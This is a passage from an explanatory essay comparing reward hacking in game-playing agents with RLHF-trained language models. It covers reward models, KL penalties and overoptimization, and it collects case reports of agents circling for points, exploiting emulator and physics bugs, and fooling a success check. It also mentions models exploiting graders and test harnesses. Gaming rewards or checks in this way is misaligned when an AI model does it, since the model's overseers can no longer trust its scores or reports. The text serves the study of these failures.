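# Reward exploitation in game agents with true rewards and in language models with learned reward models

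## The comparison and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make actions that earned more reward more likely. Sometimes a program earns high reward through behavior that defeats its designers' purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from a reward based on whether it won or lost each game. Chatbots such as ChatGPT learned in part through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a neural network estimates what people would prefer and the estimate serves as the reward. A common view is that a reward based on game results is nearly safe from reward hacking, while one based on estimated preferences is not.

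Andrej Karpathy, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, expressed that view in an August 2024 post titled *RLHF is just barely RL*. He wrote that AlphaGo optimized what mattered, winning, while RLHF optimizes a "vibe check". To show the difference, he imagined training AlphaGo the way companies train chatbots. Developers would show people two Go positions and ask which they like better. They would collect perhaps 100,000 such comparisons and train a network to agree with the average answer. The program would then learn moves that lead to positions the network scores highly.

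Karpathy gave two reasons why this would not produce interesting results. People's impressions of a position can mislead, because they are only a stand-in for winning. And a network with billions of parameters will, more or less by accident, give very high scores to some strange positions unlike anything in its training data, and the learning program will find them. He saw the same thing in language models, which after too much RLHF may answer many prompts with something like "the the the the". Adding the bad examples to the training data helps until the model finds others, so developers stop RLHF after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

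These faults are separate. The first would remain even if the network copied human taste perfectly. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move, known as Move 37, that was so odd that Go players suspected the operator had made a mistake, as its lead researcher David Silver recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Human judges comparing positions would plausibly have marked it down. The second fault comes from the network's errors where nobody supplied a comparison, so perfect human taste would not remove it.

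Karpathy did think RLHF was useful on balance, mainly because people can pick the best of several poems more easily than they can write one. He also wrote that nobody had yet convincingly run "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. That claim is now dated, since his review of 2025, which Willison (2025) excerpted, describes models that learned reasoning-like strategies from automatically checkable rewards in mathematics and code. But The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports that he called reward functions "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game.

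### Policies and the three game signals

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action. The actions are moves in Go and tokens (words or word fragments) in a language model. Training changes the policy to increase its expected total reward.

Games supply reward in three ways, which people often conflate. A win signal arrives once, at the end, and is +1 for winning and −1 for losing. A score arrives during play, as in Atari games, and may not match what a person would call playing well. A shaped reward is extra reward that designers add for intermediate steps to make learning easier. For example, designers could reward a chess program for each captured piece, but the program might then learn to capture pieces but lose the game. In the best-known case of reward hacking in games, a racing boat circled for points instead of finishing the course. That case involved no win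 signal.

DeepMind began training AlphaGo by teaching a network to predict the moves of expert human players, as *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016) describes. It then copied that network's weights into a second one, which improved by playing games for a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. RLHF also follows imitation with reinforcement. A language model learns to predict human text, is usually trained on examples of good answers, and only then learns from reward. Unlike AlphaGo's reward, the usual RLHF reward includes a term for staying close to the model trained by imitation.

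### How RLHF works

The method came from work on games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) hid the environment's reward from the agent and asked people to compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment, and a network trained on their judgments predicted the reward for the rest. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

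First, the language model writes several replies to the same prompt and a person picks the best. Ziegler and colleagues offered four at a time; pairs are now the standard textbook case. Next comes the reward model, typically a copy of the language model whose last layer now outputs a single number, the score r. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

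$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose reply A scores 1.5 and reply B scores 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices more probable. If the labeler picks A, the penalty for this pair is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler picks B, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and the scores shift more.

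The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between scores. Adding ten to every score leaves them unchanged, which is why both teams rescaled their reward model's output to a standard range. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. One unit of r corresponds to about 174 Elo points. But while Elo ratings are based on the results of actual games, a reward model also has to score replies that nobody has ever compared.

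For their summarization models, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 human comparisons, then had the policy produce two million samples for the reward model to score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers fit the reward model to predict comparisons but then use it to train a policy. A reward model can predict comparisons between ordinary replies well and still be bad for training, because the policy moves toward whatever the reward model overrates.

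In the last step the policy learns to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply that the policy π writes, and π_ref is the reference policy, a fixed copy of the model from before this stage. The first term is the average score from the reward model. The second, the KL anchor, penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used it to keep some variety in the output and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks it also helped define the task, since they asked people to judge only style and relied on the anchor for coherence. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues say they added the penalty to mitigate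 overoptimization, the stage of training at which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls.

### KL divergence

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions P and Q it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

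In a simple example, a model has only two possible replies, one sensible and one gibberish. The reference policy writes the sensible one 99% of the time. After training, the policy writes each reply half the time. Then KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61 nats. The divergence is this large mainly because the gibberish reply is now fifty times as likely as before.

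With β at 0.1, that drift costs 0.16 units of reward. So the even split beats staying put whenever the reward model scores the gibberish more than about a third of a unit above the sensible reply. The anchor puts a price on drift, and a large enough error in the reward model can pay it. (The policy that does best under this objective has an exact formula: the reference policy with each reply's probability multiplied by e^{r/β} and then rescaled.)

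The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them in the example changes the answer from 1.61 to 0.64. If the policy never writes gibberish, KL(π‖π_ref) is only 0.01, but KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite because the reference still sometimes writes it. RLHF uses the first order, KL(π‖π_ref). *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes that this heavily penalizes actions the base policy never takes, but doesn't require the new policy to keep doing everything the old one did. This order seems suitable because the reward model is probably least reliable on unfamiliar replies, but it also lets the policy lose variety with little penalty.

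### Four meanings of "true reward"

Christiano and colleagues use "true reward" for the reward built into the game or simulator. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses "true objective" for what the developers actually want, which nobody observes directly. In some experiments, another neural network defines the true reward. Arguments about whether AlphaGo, unlike ChatGPT, had a true reward often switch between these meanings, so the comparison needs separate names for four things.

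| | Go program trained on wins | Agent trained on a game score | Chatbot trained with RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's intent | Strong play under the rules | Playing the game as a person would understand it | Helpful, accurate answers |
| Implemented reward | +1 or −1 at the end | Points | Reward model's score, less the KL penalty |
| Learned estimate of reward | None | None | The reward model |
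| Learned estimate of outcome | Value network | Value network, in many designs | A network predicting the reward model's score, in some designs |

People decide the top row, but no signal measures it perfectly, including human judgment. Researchers on Ziegler's team agreed with one another on about 60% of the four-way comparisons they made, where guessing would give 25%. Their summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, possibly because labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the error was in the labelers' choices, which the reward model had learned well enough.

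People forget the bottom row. AlphaGo had a network that took a position as input and returned a number, and the "vibe check" in Karpathy's thought experiment could fairly be described the same way. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) explains that in AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, the network that proposes moves also predicts the expected reward from continuing the game from that position. So the presence of a fallible learned evaluator can't be what separates Go programs from chatbots.

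Game agents with true rewards and language models with learned reward models differ in where corrections come from. If a value network overrates a position, the program steers toward it and loses the game, and that result becomes training data that lowers the estimate, at least for positions that its own games reach. If a frozen reward model (one that developers do not update during training) overrates a kind of reply, the policy learns to produce such replies and receives the high reward. The training loop does not detect the mistake, because the overrated score is itself the result used for training.

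### The common claim in four parts

Goodhart's law, in its popular wording, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People cite it for games and chatbots alike, so it does not by itself say why one should be safer than the other. The common view needs four more specific claims:

1. Agents trained on wins seldom hack their reward.
2. Learned rewards degrade when a policy optimizes hard against them.
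3. They degrade because they are learned.
4. The KL anchor is what contains the damage.

One could accept the first two and reject the others, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

On the first claim, Karpathy went further than "seldom" and called the reward in a closed game like Go "impossible to game". A single well-documented case would refute that. Case reports can't show whether exploitation seldom happens, though, because nobody counts the training runs in which nothing odd happened, and Dharna and colleagues gathered their 26 anecdotes for being surprising. The reports still help distinguish kinds of exploitation. Dharna and colleagues separate agents that satisfy the letter of a flawed reward from agents that break the intended limits of their environment, and a win signal offers no obvious protection against the second kind. Adversarial tests, where researchers train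 an opponent to find a Go program's weaknesses, reveal a different problem. A program that loses to a bizarre strategy has a bad estimate of the outcome somewhere, but it has not collected any unearned reward.

Testing the second claim requires a measure of quality that is separate from the reward model throughout training, and asking people each time is too expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaces the human judges with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labels the data used to train a smaller reward model, the policy trains against the smaller model, and the gold model's scores are used to measure the policy's quality. This can show exactly when the two models' scores diverge, but not whether people would agree with the gold model, which is also a learned network. Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes this divergence from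 ordinary overfitting, because the policy gets better at earning the reward model's score on new prompts as well as training prompts. The problem is what the score measures.

Informed people disagree about the third claim. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls overoptimization "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward is a learned model, unlike the reward functions of traditional reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues argue that any evaluator compresses a rich human goal into something simpler. On their account, a program that checks final answers does this just as a network does, since it may give the same mark to a valid argument and a fabricated one. Lambert's other writing is partly compatible with this view. His *Lecture 10* describes checkable rewards as much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, but *Lecture 9*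 notes that models now exploit graders and test harnesses. *OpenAI's o3*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, attributes overoptimization in the earlier robot-control era to brittle environments, with no reward model involved.

Comparing AlphaGo with ChatGPT won't resolve this, because Go also has fixed rules, an exact simulator that takes little compute, and an opponent who punishes mistakes, any of which might explain the difference. Karpathy's thought experiment is better designed than the comparison it illustrates because it keeps the game and changes only the reward. The most direct evidence on the third claim comes from real experiments of that form, and from experiments in which a program, rather than a reward model, scores a language model's output during training.

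Practitioners have mostly treated the anchor (the KL penalty) as the main safeguard, and Lambert calls it "the main lever in practice", but the experimental support is thinner than that suggests. Gao and colleagues found that, in their setup, the penalty raised the reward model's score at a given KL distance without measurably improving the gold score, though they warned that the result could be sensitive to training settings. Other measures might be what limits exploitation. Developers stop training early, as Karpathy described. They can also collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes, which Christiano and colleagues credit with preventing exploitation of the learned reward; for one of Ziegler's summarization tasks, labelers preferred the policy trained that way 71% of the time. A proof can establish what the anchor guarantees under a stated assumption about the reward model's errors,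 but whether real reward models meet that assumption has to be measured. To test whether the penalty does more than limit how far the policy drifts, an experiment has to compare policies that have drifted equally far with and without it.

Reports on production models show what happens at full scale, under pressures that laboratory setups don't fully reproduce, but they can seldom isolate a cause because companies change many things between one model and the next. A deployed model's behavior can also differ from what its training rewarded. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for the exploitation of flawed rewards during training, and separately studies how finished models exploit flaws in the tasks they receive. According to the paper, this later behavior often grows out of reward hacking. A chatbot's cheating on a task is therefore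 some evidence about its training, but rather weak evidence about which part of the training was at fault.

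## Case reports of agents exploiting emulator and simulator bugs

An agent can cheat even when its reward describes exactly what the designers want, because there may be bugs in the environment, the software that works out what each action does. For example, if a racing game rewards an agent only for finishing first, and a bug lets cars drive through a wall, the agent may learn to drive through the wall.

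Game agents usually train in an emulator or a simulator. An emulator runs an old game's original code on a modern computer, so it keeps the game's bugs and may add new ones. A simulator computes what happens in an invented world, often with simplified physics. The agent may play millions of times, and if it happens to trigger a bug that increases its reward, training reinforces that behavior just as it reinforces skillful play.

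### Q*bert

In the 1982 arcade game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and scores points for changing their colour. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used Q*bert and seven other Atari games to test an evolution strategy, a simple search method from the 1970s. The method starts with a neural network of about 1.7 million random weights. In each round, it makes 798 randomly altered copies of the network, plays one game with each and ranks them by score. A weighted average of the best 50 becomes the next network.

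Researchers trained three networks on Q*bert, each for ten hours on 400 processors. The best one completed the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, but the platforms started to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. The researchers did not know why the game responded this way.

Over 30 test games this network averaged 263,242 ± 433,050 points. The spread is larger than the average because the network failed to trigger the bug in 22 games and scored low, so the other eight must have averaged well over 900,000. The weights were the same in every game and only the starting conditions differed, by up to 30 idle steps, so triggering the bug evidently depended on a precise series of moves. The other two networks averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

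*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of such stories, puts the earlier record at around 24,000, so a game that triggered the bug scored about forty times the record. The original developers of Q*bert, who had worked on a different version, had not known about the bug. Neither account mentions a fix.

The evolution strategy also found a second trick. When an enemy was next to it, the agent jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died. The agent collected points for this and repeated the process. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the agent lost a life with each jump but earned enough points to win one back, which would mean it was using the game's ordinary rules. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, wrote that a known bug stopped the game from counting the lost life. These accounts contradict each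 other, so it is unclear whether the trick relied on a bug.

### Emulator bugs that lowered the score

Emulator bugs can also penalize an agent for playing well. Most Atari research uses the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of about 60 games running in an emulator. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, 2019) trained agents on 61 of its games and found that in Asterix the emulator sent a reward of minus one million whenever the score reached one million. An agent that reached 1,050,000 would therefore end with 50,000, far less than one that died at 950,000. Their agent's scores rose to a million and then jumped around at random, although it was playing almost perfectly. They found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender.

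This probably distorted published comparisons more than it distorted learning. Like many Atari researchers, Toromanoff and colleagues limited each reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so a loss of a million points would have counted as a loss of one. They proposed detecting huge negative rewards and ignoring them, since no game in the set had a genuine reward below −1,000.

Toromanoff and colleagues also found that BattleZone, and less often Yar's Revenge, could get stuck so that more than 20 hours of random actions brought neither a reward nor a game over. Earlier researchers had usually stopped each game after 5 or 30 minutes, which hid the problem. Toromanoff and colleagues removed the time limit and instead ended any game that went five minutes without a reward.

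In 2018, Tim Salimans and Richard Chen of OpenAI trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge using a single recorded human game. The agent scored 74,500, compared with the human's 71,500. It exploited an emulator flaw to make a key reappear, which the human had not done. It also collected more diamonds than the human, so it is unclear how much of the higher score came from the bug.

A very high score does not by itself show that an agent has used a bug, though. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) later reported an average score of 1,731,645 on the same game, above the human record of 1.2 million. They said a time limit of 400,000 frames held the score down. Without it, one agent often passed 40 million points in about 58 hours of continuous play. Someone has to watch what the agent does to tell whether its score comes from playing for a long time or from exploiting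 a bug like the one in Q*bert.

### Hide-and-seek

Agents can also exploit a simulator while their opponents are learning. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated area with boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, the hiders earned +1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Both teams learned by playing against each other, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

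The reward matches the aim of hide-and-seek well, but the agents found loopholes in the simulated world. In early versions the play area had no edges, and Dharna and colleagues report that hiders always won by using their head start to grab a wall and run away forever, holding the wall behind them as a shield. The researchers added boundary walls and a penalty of −10 for straying too far. When Baker and colleagues later tested four simpler versions without walls, hiders in two of them again ran off, this time behind boxes.

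The best-known exploit is box surfing. Hiders had learned to build shelters from boxes and lock the ramps far away so that seekers could not climb in. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million games, seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This was possible because an agent could push itself even when it was off the ground, and if it held on to the box beneath it, the box moved too.

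Baker and colleagues left box surfing in the environment, and the hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building a shelter. The researchers counted both behaviors among six stages of increasingly advanced strategy, but they also listed surfing among the unwanted exploits they hoped future environments would avoid, so they apparently hadn't decided in advance whether to allow it.

Hiders also found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at a certain angle, it went through the wall and out of the game, so the seekers could no longer use it. The gain from such tricks is hard to express as a number like the million points in Q*bert, because whatever one team wins the other loses.

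A learning opponent offers some protection against exploits because it earns reward by countering each new one, but this works only when a counter exists. Seekers could not catch a hider that could run forever, so the researchers had to intervene.

### StarCraft, NetHack and Tetris

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each soldier, and the agents must learn to fight as a team. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments that used no shaped reward. The rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was going well.

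When the team watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to move their soldiers out of the area where the agents controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought rather well. Foerster gave no figure for the gain. The team fixed the problem by stopping the built-in player from taking over at the boundary.

They could instead have subtracted points for leaving the area. Dharna and colleagues say they would then have classed the case as a flawed reward, although the agents' behavior would have been identical. So the line between a bad reward and a bad environment depends partly on which one the designers choose to repair. (Other agents in the same challenge let enemies' shields recharge so that they could earn points for damaging them again, which is more clearly a fault in the reward.)

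A case from NetHack involved both a learned reward and a reward written in code. NetHack is a text-based dungeon game, and one standard task is to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. Martin Klissarov and colleagues developed Motif, a method that trains a reward model on a language model's judgments of what looks like progress. They then used that reward to train an agent by reinforcement learning. Separate code checked whether the agent had reached the Oracle.

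Dharna and colleagues explain that the agent stayed on the first level and hunted for a monster called a yellow mold. Eating the mold made the character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen kept changing its appearance at random. Often, a nearby monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and the code recorded a success. The agent therefore appeared to succeed 40% of the time, where earlier methods had often failed.

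The reward model may have led the agent toward this discovery, but the handwritten check accepted the false Oracle. A program can give a wrong result about whether an agent has done its task, just as a neural network can. Dharna and colleagues do not mention a fix, but an obvious one would be to check the monster's actual identity instead of its appearance.

The Tetris case is famous but fits the pattern less well. In 2013 the computer scientist Tom Murphy wrote a program that played Nintendo games. It used a recording of a person playing to find numbers in the game's memory that tended to go up, then searched for button presses that would raise them further. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly. Just before it would have lost, it paused the game and left it paused.

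Murphy's program inferred its objective from the recording, so the game supplied no true reward for it to exploit, though people often say the agent was told not to lose. Pausing was not a bug either, since every player can do it. Murphy could have closed the loophole by removing the pause button, but the program would still have played Tetris badly.

### Why board games offer fewer loopholes

These cases show that rewarding wins does not by itself prevent exploitation. The StarCraft agents seem to have been rewarded for winning, and the hide-and-seek reward was close to a win signal. Karpathy's claim that Go is "impossible to game" must therefore depend on some property of Go other than its reward for winning.

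One difference is that a Go program has at most 362 choices per turn on a standard board (361 points and a pass), and a few rules determine which are legal and who has won. A hide-and-seek agent moves through continuous space, and its physics engine must handle every possible collision between bodies, boxes, ramps and walls. Any of these collisions could make the software behave in a way the designers did not expect.

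It also matters that people wrote down the rules of Go separately from any program. Q*bert is fully coded too, but hardly anyone could say exactly what its code should do in every situation, and the blinking platforms went unnoticed for decades. In Go and poker, a strange move that wins is a good move. Libratus, a poker program that beat leading professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 into pots of only $100 or $200. Noam Brown, who led the project, recalls that good players had associated such bets with bad play. The rules allowed these bets, so nobody called them cheating, and professionals later copied the idea.

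Agents can exploit software bugs even in games with simple rules. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 university tournament of five-in-a-row, a relative of tic-tac-toe, on an infinitely large board. One student entry was a neural network trained by simulated evolution, which learned to open with a move enormously far away. It won many games this way because the other programs tried to enlarge their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss.

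In this case, the game was simple and the agent was rewarded for winning, but the environment included the opponents' software. A fixed-size board prevents this exploit. Self-play, where a program trains against copies of itself, probably helps too, because both sides run the same code, so a move that crashes the opponent is likely to stop the whole training run instead of earning a win.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody in these reports tested it. A direct test would be to keep the win signal the same, make the environment more complicated, and count the exploits.

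### Whether stronger search finds more exploits

Earlier agents had attempted the NetHack task without finding the hallucination trick. According to Dharna and colleagues, Motif's developers suspected that their method searched the game more thoroughly and so reached rarer parts of it. If so, better agents may find exploits in environments that seem safe with today's agents.

The hide-and-seek results partly support this. Agents started surfing on boxes long after they had learned to use ramps. When Baker and colleagues weakened training by using much smaller batches of experience for each update, the agents never reached the stage of locking the ramps away, which comes before surfing. They also failed to learn the legitimate strategies, so the same increase in training strength produced both skill and exploits.

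Q*bert is harder to fit into this account because the method that found the blinking platforms was decades old and very simple. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also ran a more sophisticated evolution strategy from OpenAI with the same amount of computing, and its best Q*bert network averaged only 12,775. They noted that separate runs of such methods can end up with very different solutions. The old method may have succeeded because it searched differently, or because it was lucky, since only one of its three main runs found the bug. But more training did help, as none of the three networks averaged more than 8,000 after a fifth of the training time.

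Predicting exploits requires considering both an agent's ability and how much unplanned behavior its environment allows, because stronger search can only find loopholes that exist. AlphaGo searched Go far more deeply than any of these agents searched their games, but its most famous surprise was a legal move.

### How researchers collected the cases

Most of these stories appear in two collections, whose stories were chosen because they were surprising. For the 2018 collection, Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists for simulated-evolution researchers, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" selection. Dharna and colleagues asked on social media for stories about AI that had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They also wrote to people who they thought had a good story, including some who had told them one at a conference.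 Of their 26 accounts, 16 were new and 10 came from interviews, papers and other public sources.

This selection of cases makes exploits look more common than they are. But researchers often fix a bug, start again and never mention it, which Lehman and colleagues gave as a reason for making their collection. Some exploits must also go unnoticed. The StarCraft team was pleased with its rising rewards and noticed the exploit only when it looked at the battles.

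The 2026 collection puts its Go and poker stories in a chapter on superhuman play, and its chapter on reward hacking includes no board or card games. This is weak evidence for the view that such games are safer, because the editors did not survey board-game projects and count the exploits.

A few of the studies give counts. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared 48 fully trained networks, three per game from each of two methods, and reported exploited bugs in only one of the eight games, Q*bert. Toromanoff and colleagues found score rollovers or endless games in five of 61 Atari games, though an agent could not necessarily benefit from these software faults. The researchers said they had found the endless games by chance and that other games probably had the same problem, so five is a minimum.

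Finding no exploits in a few programs can be weak evidence that exploitation is rare. If someone inspected ten independent Go programs and found no exploits, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. With a hundred programs, the limit would fall to about 3%. The case reports are good evidence that exploitation happens under many kinds of reward, but the claim that it is rare in games like Go is an inference from how those games work.

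## Case reports of game scores and shaped rewards that missed the designer's intent

Even when a game has no bugs and counts points exactly as its makers planned, an agent can collect them in a way nobody wanted. This matters for Karpathy's comparison because people often treat a game's score, like a win, as a true reward.

### CoastRunners

The best-known case comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Most people understand the aim of the motorboat game CoastRunners to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so it included the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning programs race.

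The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20% higher than human players achieved. Circling also earned more points than a boat could get by completing the course in the normal way, so more training would not have stopped the agent from doing it.

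A simplified example shows why. Most reinforcement learning algorithms discount future reward, which means that they multiply it by a number slightly below 1 for every step of delay. Suppose this discount factor is 0.99 and a circling boat earns one point every 10 steps forever. The first point is worth 0.99¹⁰ now, the second 0.99²⁰, and so on, which adds up to

$$\frac{0.99^{10}}{1-0.99^{10}} \approx 9.5$$

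Suppose that finishing the race takes 200 steps and earns 20 points. At the start, those points are worth 20 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 2.7. The finish would have to be worth about 71 points to match circling. Raising the discount factor gives later rewards more weight, but it widens the gap. At 0.999, circling is worth about 99 and finishing about 16.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind post, says that the agent received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks, which sounds as if researchers had added it. OpenAI's earlier first-hand account makes clear that the points were the game's own score. "Shaping reward" does still describe what the targets do, which is to draw players along the route. This works on people because they also care about finishing.

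CoastRunners was almost certainly a browser game, although Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), a teaching text, and Dharna and colleagues call it an Atari game. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), which announced the software used in the experiment, lists Atari games separately from Flash games, which ran in a web browser. It also mentions reinforcement learning on several Flash racing games.

OpenAI's software could read an Atari score from the game's memory, but Flash games stored their scores in too many different ways, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read the digits off the screen. If CoastRunners worked like the other Flash games, even its "true" score reached the agent through a learned network, though reading digits is much easier than judging what people prefer.

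Agents also exploited scores in games other than CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018), which released over 1,000 console games for research, reports "numerous examples" of agents farming points instead of completing the mission. Characters in Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance got stuck in endless loops this way. OpenAI gave no count, so the rate is unknown. Rewarding points worked well in games such as Gradius, where the player earns points by shooting enemies and has to dodge them to survive.

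### Camping in NetHack

To win NetHack, a player must descend through about 50 dungeon levels, fetch an amulet and carry it back to the surface. Players call this ascending. It is so rare that an agent rewarded only for ascending would learn nothing, so researchers usually reward the in-game score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the benchmark, called the score a "sensible proxy" for progress but noted that experts can win while keeping it as low as possible.

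The NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge ranked entries by number of ascensions (wins), then by median score, then by mean score. No entry ascended, so the median score decided the ranking. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that many teams pursued score at the expense of going deeper. Some kept their characters on the top levels, away from dangerous monsters. This probably contributed to the many deaths from starvation, since a character that doesn't explore runs out of food. The winner's median score was 5,300, while the average in a sample of 20,000 winning human games was 6.98 million.

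People programmed at least some of these agents to camp on the early levels, although Dharna and colleagues describe the behavior as learned. The top three entries were handwritten programs. The winner, AutoAscend, stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8 and then descended rapidly, according to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024). Two entries in the neural-network category also showed signs of staying on the first level, but the better one used a network only for fighting and explored using handwritten rules.

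The competition is therefore weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does and better evidence about the score, because programmers who knew how to win NetHack also gave up descending when the score decided the prize. The organizers ran the game separately from the entries so that nobody could tamper with the scores, which kept the scores accurate but did not make them a measure of progress.

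Hambro and colleagues suggested that future contests track achievements instead. Four years later, *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still uses changes in the score as NetHack's reward, but it also reports a separate measure of progress.

### Dying on purpose in Road Runner

In the Atari game Road Runner, a bird runs from a coyote and scores points by eating seed. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, describe a known exploit in which the agent kills itself at a precise moment. The death sends it back to repeat part of the first level, where it earns more than on the second, which takes a long time to master.

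Saunders and colleagues call this exploit a local optimum, meaning a strategy that beats small variations of itself but is not the best available. An agent that had mastered the second level would presumably score more, so the fault, unlike in CoastRunners, may lie in the learning rather than the score. Discounting probably made the problem worse. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, a point 500 steps away is worth less than a hundredth of a point now.

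Saunders and colleagues wanted to stop the agent from dying on the first level. A person watched it play for four and a half hours and blocked fatal moves, and then a neural network trained on those decisions took over the blocking. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The network had apparently not learned to recognize danger in that position.

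The agent earned its points from the game and received a penalty for each blocked move. It learned to get around a network trained on human judgments by moving to a part of the screen where the network made mistakes, much as Karpathy expects a policy to do with a reward model. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the network's training labels and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

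### Clipped rewards

Some of the best-known Atari agents trained on a modified version of the game's score. DQN, a DeepMind program that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen, received the change in score at each frame as its reward, which its developers clipped to between −1 and 1. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that scores vary so much between games that no single training setup would suit them all without clipping. However, clipping also prevents the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones.

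*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that clipping rewards "radically changes" the objective. If every reward in a game is larger than 1, the clipped agent maximizes how often it scores, regardless of how many points it gets each time. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and the first ghost 200, but after clipping each is worth 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) found that a clipped agent gave ghosts no more priority than pellets. An agent trained on the unclipped score, with a method called Pop-Art to keep the numbers manageable, learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

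Clipping rewards did not always hurt performance. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent, which learned from unclipped rewards, learned to shoot a mothership quickly. This earned many points and moved it on to the next level, but its overall results were worse than with clipping. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on 57 Atari games, and its median score relative to human players was 110% with clipping and 101% without. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests that clipping can help because collecting as many rewards as possible, whatever their size, happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

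A less faithful reward can produce a better score because it is easier to learn from. Successes on Atari are not straightforward evidence that training on a true reward is safe, because agents with clipped rewards trained on a proxy for the score, which was itself a proxy for playing well.

### Shield farming in StarCraft

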